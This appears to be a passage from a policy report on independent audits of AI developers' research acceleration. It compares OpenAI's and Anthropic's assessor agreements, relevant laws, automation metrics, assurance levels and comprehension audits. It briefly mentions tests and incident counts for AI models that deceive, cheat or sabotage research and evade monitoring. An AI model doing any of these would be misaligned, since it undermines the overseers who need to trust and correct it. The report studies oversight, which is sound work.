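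OpenAI also controls whom Apollo can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that OpenAI has pre-approved certain employees for these conversations. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She argued that talking to staff helps assessors find their blind spots.

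Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team in many cases, and that it can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral party, but it disclosed the lawsuit, and its main points about access match NPR's.

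OpenAI's own description is more generous. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says it gives assessors "deep access" to some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible staff. It told NPR that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a way to get official statements about things they learned informally.

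The agreements give outsiders more access than ordinary pre-release testing does, but less than employees have, since employees don't usually need approval to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord and doesn't mention the pledge.

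Critics also link the programme to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded assessors. Korbak called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". NPR's story includes OpenAI's defence of the assessment programme but no explanation from the company for the dismissals, so it doesn't establish that the dismissals were related to the employees' contact with assessors.

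Losing such a contact for any reason can slow an investigation, because that person knows where the records are and who can explain them. An audit agreement should require the developer to name a deputy from the start and let the assessor interview any contact who leaves. It should also protect employees from punishment for answering an assessor's questions honestly, because staff who have seen colleagues dismissed may otherwise be reluctant to talk.

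### The terms compared

| Agreement | People and time | Access | Control of publication | Research acceleration in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's spring review, Anthropic | March–May 2026 | Non-public supplement, joint Slack channel, summaries of follow-ups | General veto, not used | Yes, as part of automated research |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, participating developers | February–March 2026 | Best internal models, data on use and pace of progress | Participants approved non-public information | Partly |
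| METR's acceleration assessment, Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | Benchmark, compute and staffing data; about 15 interviews | Redaction of anything non-public | Yes, as the main subject |
| METR's embedded team, Anthropic | Six people, announced October 2026 | Internal systems, except customer data, privileged information and architecture | Redaction in narrow categories, no veto | Not named |
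| Accenture, Anthropic | Announced September 2026 | Employee-like access promised | More limited rights than METR's team | Not named |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Redaction of confidential information; attestation for staff statements | No |
| METR, OpenAI | First phase, from November 2026 | Samples and monitoring records from one training run | Redaction of confidential information | No |
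| Transluce, OpenAI | First phase, from November 2026 | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | Redaction of confidential information | No |
| Goodfire, OpenAI | First phase, from November 2026 | Internal workings of models during training | Redaction of confidential information | No |

METR had weak publication rights for its acceleration assessment. Its embedded team at Anthropic has stronger rights but no announced plan to study acceleration. An assessor would need one agreement that covers acceleration and grants the stronger publication rights.

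Some of the access at OpenAI would be useful in an acceleration audit. Apollo will see evidence from internal model use, and METR will see samples from a very large training run. But those samples don't show who designed the training method, how many earlier attempts failed or how much compute agents used in developing it. OpenAI publishes figures on its agents' running time and spending, and could add a check of them to an existing agreement fairly cheaply.

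### What a small team can cover

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's embedded team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell says those examiners work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and suggests judging Anthropic by whether it adds assessors as its models become more capable.

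An outside team may get only a few days on site. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, two days on site. It then invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. If all three were there every day, they had 18 person-days, compared with about 138 for METR's acceleration assessment (2.5 people for 11 weeks) and roughly 520 for Apollo's team if all six work full-time.

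The three investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A small team can use agents to find relevant records, but people need to check the records behind any important claim.

Krell's objection is more serious for a safety audit than for an estimate of average acceleration. If one project in 1,000 involves a dangerous incident, a random sample of 400 projects would include no such project about 67 percent of the time. A sample of 400 tasks would be enough to estimate AI's average contribution to within a few percentage points. If two people each spent an hour rating each task, the work would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. METR's acceleration team had about 28 working weeks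 in total, so it could have done this but would have had little time left for interviews and compute records.

Sampling works less well if a few projects produce most of the progress. Suppose three of a developer's 1,000 projects account for half of its efficiency gain. A random sample of 400 would miss all three about 22 percent of the time. The assessor should examine the largest projects individually and sample from the rest.

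### Terms for an acceleration audit

An assessor needs the raw logs of code changes, agent sessions and experiments, not just totals. These logs contain the developer's methods, which competitors would want. The assessor could analyse the logs on the developer's own computers and take away only totals and ratings. This also protects customer data, which the developer could remove first, as long as it reports how many records it removed.

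Compute accounts are just as sensitive, because they would help a competitor work out the size of a developer's next model. The assessor could publish them as an index, with each category starting at 100. Training compute might go from 100 to 300 in a year and agent inference from 100 to 2,000. Readers would see the growth rates without learning how many chips the developer has. But if the developer ever disclosed the real figure for one month, anyone could calculate the others.

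Readers would also need each category's share of spending, but rounded shares would often be enough. In the earlier example, where staff doubled, experiment compute tripled and agent inference grew twentyfold, research effort grew about 3.2-fold if agents took 10 percent of spending. If readers knew only that the agents' share was between 5 and 15 percent, and the rest was split in the same proportions as before, they could still tell that research effort grew between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold.

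Interviews have to be confidential, and the assessor has to choose the interviewees from the full staff list. If a developer approves interviewees in advance, it can select the teams where AI has helped most, or least. The developer might reasonably worry that an employee's mistaken claim will be published, so it could see the claims, without names, before publication and submit evidence against any it considers wrong. In a team of three, even an anonymous claim may identify its source, so the assessor should combine answers from several teams.

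The assessor must also be able to choose which projects to examine. A developer may have good reason to exclude some, such as classified work or an unannounced product. It should then disclose how much compute the excluded projects used, so that the assessor can calculate a range for the overall speedup. Suppose the excluded projects used 20 percent of experiment compute, and AI sped up the others by an average of 1.5x. If the speedup on the excluded projects could be anywhere from 1x to 3x, the compute-weighted average for the whole programme is between 1.4x and 1.8x.

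Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation has to protect the assessor's confidential information as well as the developer's, partly because a hidden test is useless once the developer has seen it. In an acceleration audit, the assessor should keep the list of sampled projects secret until the developer has preserved the records for every project on it. An assessor who works on company hardware, as METR's embedded team does, also needs somewhere private to store interview notes.

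Finally, the assessor needs the right to publish an unfavourable estimate and to name the kinds of evidence that the developer withheld. A high estimate can be unfavourable because it may bring the developer closer to a safety threshold that requires stronger safeguards, and a low one because it may disappoint investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's November reports came out, so it had reason to care about both. The agreement should let the assessor publish the central estimate and its range by a fixed date, whatever the result.

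Anthropic redacted the causes of its speed-up partly to keep other developers from copying its methods and moving faster. That is a serious reason to withhold the causes, but a much weaker one for withholding the size of the speed-up. METR published an estimate of about twofold without revealing how Anthropic achieved it, though the figure may still push competitors to hurry. Redactions could also expire, since a training method that needs protection today may be common knowledge in two years. Publishing the redacted material then would let other researchers check the original estimate.

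Apollo Research argues that an outside assessor can review a developer's sensitive information and report only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible without exposing its secrets. This works well when the evidence clearly supports one answer. In METR's assessment, however, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what it meant. Readers therefore have to trust one team's judgement as well as its honesty.

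A second assessor could reduce that problem by analysing the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules, without first seeing METR's answer. If METR arrived at 1.9 and the other team at 1.3, the public would learn something important about how uncertain the estimates are, even without seeing the data. A second team would also mean more people know the developer's secrets, so it could be small and work only on the developer's premises. thezvi prefers a more forceful option and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators can read METR's full report.

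## Laws and proposed audit standards

A subpoena could reveal METR's full report, but that report covers only one assessment. To measure acceleration regularly, an assessor needs either the developer's agreement or a law that compels disclosure. Legislators wrote most of the current rules on frontier AI to manage catastrophic risks, so an assessor would get acceleration data through them only indirectly, if at all.

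| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would it give an assessor acceleration data? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since 1 January 2026 | No, though the state may receive some in confidence |
| SB 813, California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Only if a developer volunteers |
| AB 1405, California | Signed in September 2026 | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
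| SB 315, Illinois | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Possibly, depending on the scope of the audits |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Began to apply in August 2025 | No, beyond some disclosure of training compute |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | It creates no right to any |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Introduced in July 2026 | No, though the government might receive some |

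### State laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", a clause quoted by Chan and colleagues that extends the framework to a company's own research. A developer could comply by describing how it monitors its agents, without disclosing how much they speed up its work. It can also redact trade secrets, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

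Under California's *SB 53*, developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A developer that considers rapid acceleration a catastrophic risk might include an estimate of the acceleration. But the office would get the developer's own conclusion without the data behind it, and the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The law also doesn't require an outside check. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers' public reports must describe the involvement of third-party evaluators only "if any" took part.

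Two newer California laws deal with the assessors. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify them. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. A certified and registered assessor could still have no right to see a developer's logs.

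New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), also requires developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither this law nor SB 53 requires disclosures specific to automated research. They add that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack.

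The annual independent audits under Illinois's SB 315 could be more useful, because an auditor who checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework may have to examine research acceleration. Several frameworks set thresholds for it. OpenAI's, for example, rates a model "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. To confirm that a model is below that level, an auditor would need some measure of how much it helps. But developers write these frameworks, and a developer that removed its threshold could also remove the auditor's reason to examine acceleration.

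### European and federal rules

The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the compute used to train general-purpose models. Its accompanying Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to their board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the Code lets companies do this with their own staff. Toner and colleagues find that neither the Code nor SB 53 does much to reveal how far research automation has gone. They also warn that the Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

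Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is legally unenforceable, so an assessor who is refused data can't go to court. OpenAI links its assessor agreements to the accord, but they don't cover research acceleration.

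The FRONTIER Act would create federal duties much like California's. Developers would send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, refers to acceleration directly. Fist and colleagues quote its provision on internal models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But the provision applies to a model that has shown this ability "when unprompted". Developers' agents mostly work on tasks that researchers give them, so a company might argue that the provision doesn't cover them. The required report would also describe what a model can do, not measure how much faster the company's research has become.

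### Fourteen metrics for research automation

Chan and colleagues' March 2026 proposal is closer to what an assessor needs. Developers would collect most of the metrics because the records are internal.

| Metric | What it measures | Who would collect it | Bearing on acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tests | Models' scores on research tasks | Developers, outside testers | Early warning |
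| Human and AI comparisons | Results from people, AI, and both together | Developers, outside researchers | Uplift on set tasks |
| Oversight tests | Share of staged sabotage that monitoring catches | Developers | None |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, cheat or sabotage | Developers, outside testers | None |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Developers | Direct measure of pace |
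| Staff surveys | Reported AI use and productivity gains | Developers, with outside survey designs | Weak evidence of uplift |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's role in choices such as starting a training run | Developers | Shows whether AI directs research |
| Time allocation | Researchers' hours on each activity | Developers, with outside software | Shows which work AI has taken over |
| Defect reviews | Share of AI output with faults, by level of review | Developers | Reveals the cost of rework |
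| Subversion incidents | AI's attempts to undermine real research | Developers | None |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Developers; outsiders can estimate | Needed for the baseline |
| Compute distribution | Split between training, experiments, agents and customers | Developers; outsiders can estimate | Needed for the baseline |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a share of research spending | Developers | Ambiguous sign of automation |
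| Permission lists | What AI may do with and without approval | Developers | Weak sign of automation |

Tracking software could use AI to classify what is on researchers' screens and measure how they spend their time, including whether they have moved from writing code to checking it. Auditors can't use it to determine p in the bottleneck formula unless the developer also kept time records from before its researchers used AI.

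The capital share is easier to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

A developer's capital share should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do, but it can rise for other reasons. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on compute and $400 million on everything else, so its capital share is 60 percent. If the price of compute rises by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 69 percent. Compute distribution helps separate these cases because it shows whether the money went to agents or to training. Comparing the agents' compute with the compute used to serve customers also helps distinguish automation from the company's general growth.

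Even the full set of metrics could miss a sudden acceleration. Chan and colleagues describe a developer that has automated nearly all its research but still depends on people for one activity, such as setting the overall direction. Automating that activity could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics. Developers would also collect most of the data, so they could understate automation to avoid government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the results or run some of the data collection, such as staff surveys.

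### AI Assurance Levels

The value of an outside check depends on what the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Tests of one system, selected documents, company statements | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
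| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records, log samples, decision records, interviews across teams | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, decisions and staff; detailed compute accounts | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Unknown methods of evasion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

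At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor draws conclusions from direct evidence and repeats some of the company's own tests, but assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is deceiving them. An AAL-3 auditor can examine anything and should detect most concealment. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company is trying to cheat. This level would suit an agreement between rival states. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

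The AAL framework is designed for safety and security claims, and acceleration isn't one of its four categories of risk. But a claim about acceleration becomes a safety claim when a developer's safeguards depend on it. A useful estimate of acceleration would need at least AAL-2, the first level that includes compute allocation records. An AAL-1 auditor could show that a model is good at research tasks but not how much the company's research had sped up. METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic, which drew on compute data and interviews, was close to AAL-2.

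AAL-3 would be more appropriate if the estimate determines whether a developer must slow down or add expensive safeguards. The developer would then have a strong reason to leave something out, and estimates of acceleration depend on complete totals. If the developer's records omit a fifth of its experiment compute, the gain per unit of compute will look 25 percent larger than it was. An AAL-2 auditor who works from samples might not notice the omission.

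Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An acceleration estimate should lapse when staff start using a much stronger model, even if the audit is only a few weeks old.

### Who should see the data

Toner et al. and Fist et al. want developers to disclose similar information, including how they divide their compute and how often people review AI's work. They differ mainly on who should see this information. Toner et al.'s workshop reached no firm recommendation, but their report suggests two tiers, with sensitive details for the government and more general figures for the public. Fist et al. generally favour public disclosure, except for some cutting-edge breakthroughs. They argue that most leading companies in the US and China already know the industry-wide technical facts, and that the public interest in each company's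 automation outweighs that company's commercial concerns.

Yet Fist and colleagues don't want the law to require these metrics. They would limit mandatory disclosure to matters such as risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how models should behave. They also want the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to place staff inside developers. Those staff could learn a lot about acceleration without a reporting law, but only at companies that let them in.

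In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act to make companies report information on frontier AI to it privately. In September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but it never finalised the rule.

OpenAI supports mandatory tracking. In September 2026 it also called for binding national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Tracking would help an assessor even if the figures stayed private at first, because nobody can go back and record last year's experiments. The value of tracking would depend on who chose the measures. A law that only required counts of agent running time, which OpenAI already publishes, would add little work for OpenAI and leave the assessor without a baseline.

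### Comprehension audits

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue that metrics like Chan and colleagues' don't show when automation has gone too far. They propose audits that test whether a developer's staff understand the research that AI produces for them.

An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and studies it. The people responsible then explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They get too little notice to learn what they didn't already understand, and they can't use AI to answer. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must know how it was designed and what it does. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of a model beyond what the field already understands.

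The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the developer must pause the release or use of any system that depends on the work until staff have fixed the problem. If a quarter of all work would fail, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces of work would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits.

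Bodkin and colleagues analysed code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. The fall in both groups suggests that AI authorship isn't the only cause, although some AI use may have gone undetected. Review habits in open-source projects may also differ from those inside a frontier developer.

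Comprehension auditors would follow code changes, experiments and compute allocation, and an acceleration assessor could use the same access. But comprehension audits don't measure speed, and a researcher may thoroughly understand an idea that came entirely from an agent. If staff can't explain why they chose a method, the assessor should also check whether an agent chose it. No frontier developer had piloted comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues published their proposal, which recommends a first trial without binding penalties.

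### Objections to mandates

Current measures may be too immature to put into law. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, and a statute that prescribed one method could lock in the wrong one for years. Toner and colleagues add that companies might respond to a law by letting their lawyers decide what to share, which could end useful informal conversations with officials. A law could avoid much of this by requiring developers to preserve raw records and admit an assessor, and by letting a technical body choose and revise the measures.

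Disclosure could also help competitors. Chan and colleagues rate compute distribution as highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's resources and research productivity. They suggest confidential reporting to the government, which could publish totals for the industry. Totals give companies little protection if few report. If only two did, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

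Delayed publication also protects secrets, and a developer can release a long series of once-secret measurements this way, as OpenAI did with its loss figures. But delay can make a figure that changes quickly almost useless. If Anthropic had published its automation index six months late, readers in August would have seen a figure under 1 percent when the current figure was 26 percent. A better rule would have developers publish the acceleration estimate promptly and the underlying data later.

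Audits also cost money and take staff time. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Few non-profits could do such work if they had to pay these bills themselves, but a levy on all large developers could cover the cost. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost only 1 percent as much as a $100 million training run. The demand on staff is harder to solve with money. Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits slow down development and safety teams, so a mandate could take time away from safety work.

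Companies may change their behaviour to improve a number that regulators watch. If stronger safeguards applied once AI led 30 percent of research tasks, a developer could stay below the limit by recording several AI-led tasks as one. If the limit applied to work without human approval, managers could approve everything without reviewing it. Regulators can reduce the incentive to do this by using several measures together and letting the assessor choose some of them after the period has ended. A developer required to preserve all its logs would then not know which ones the assessor will check.
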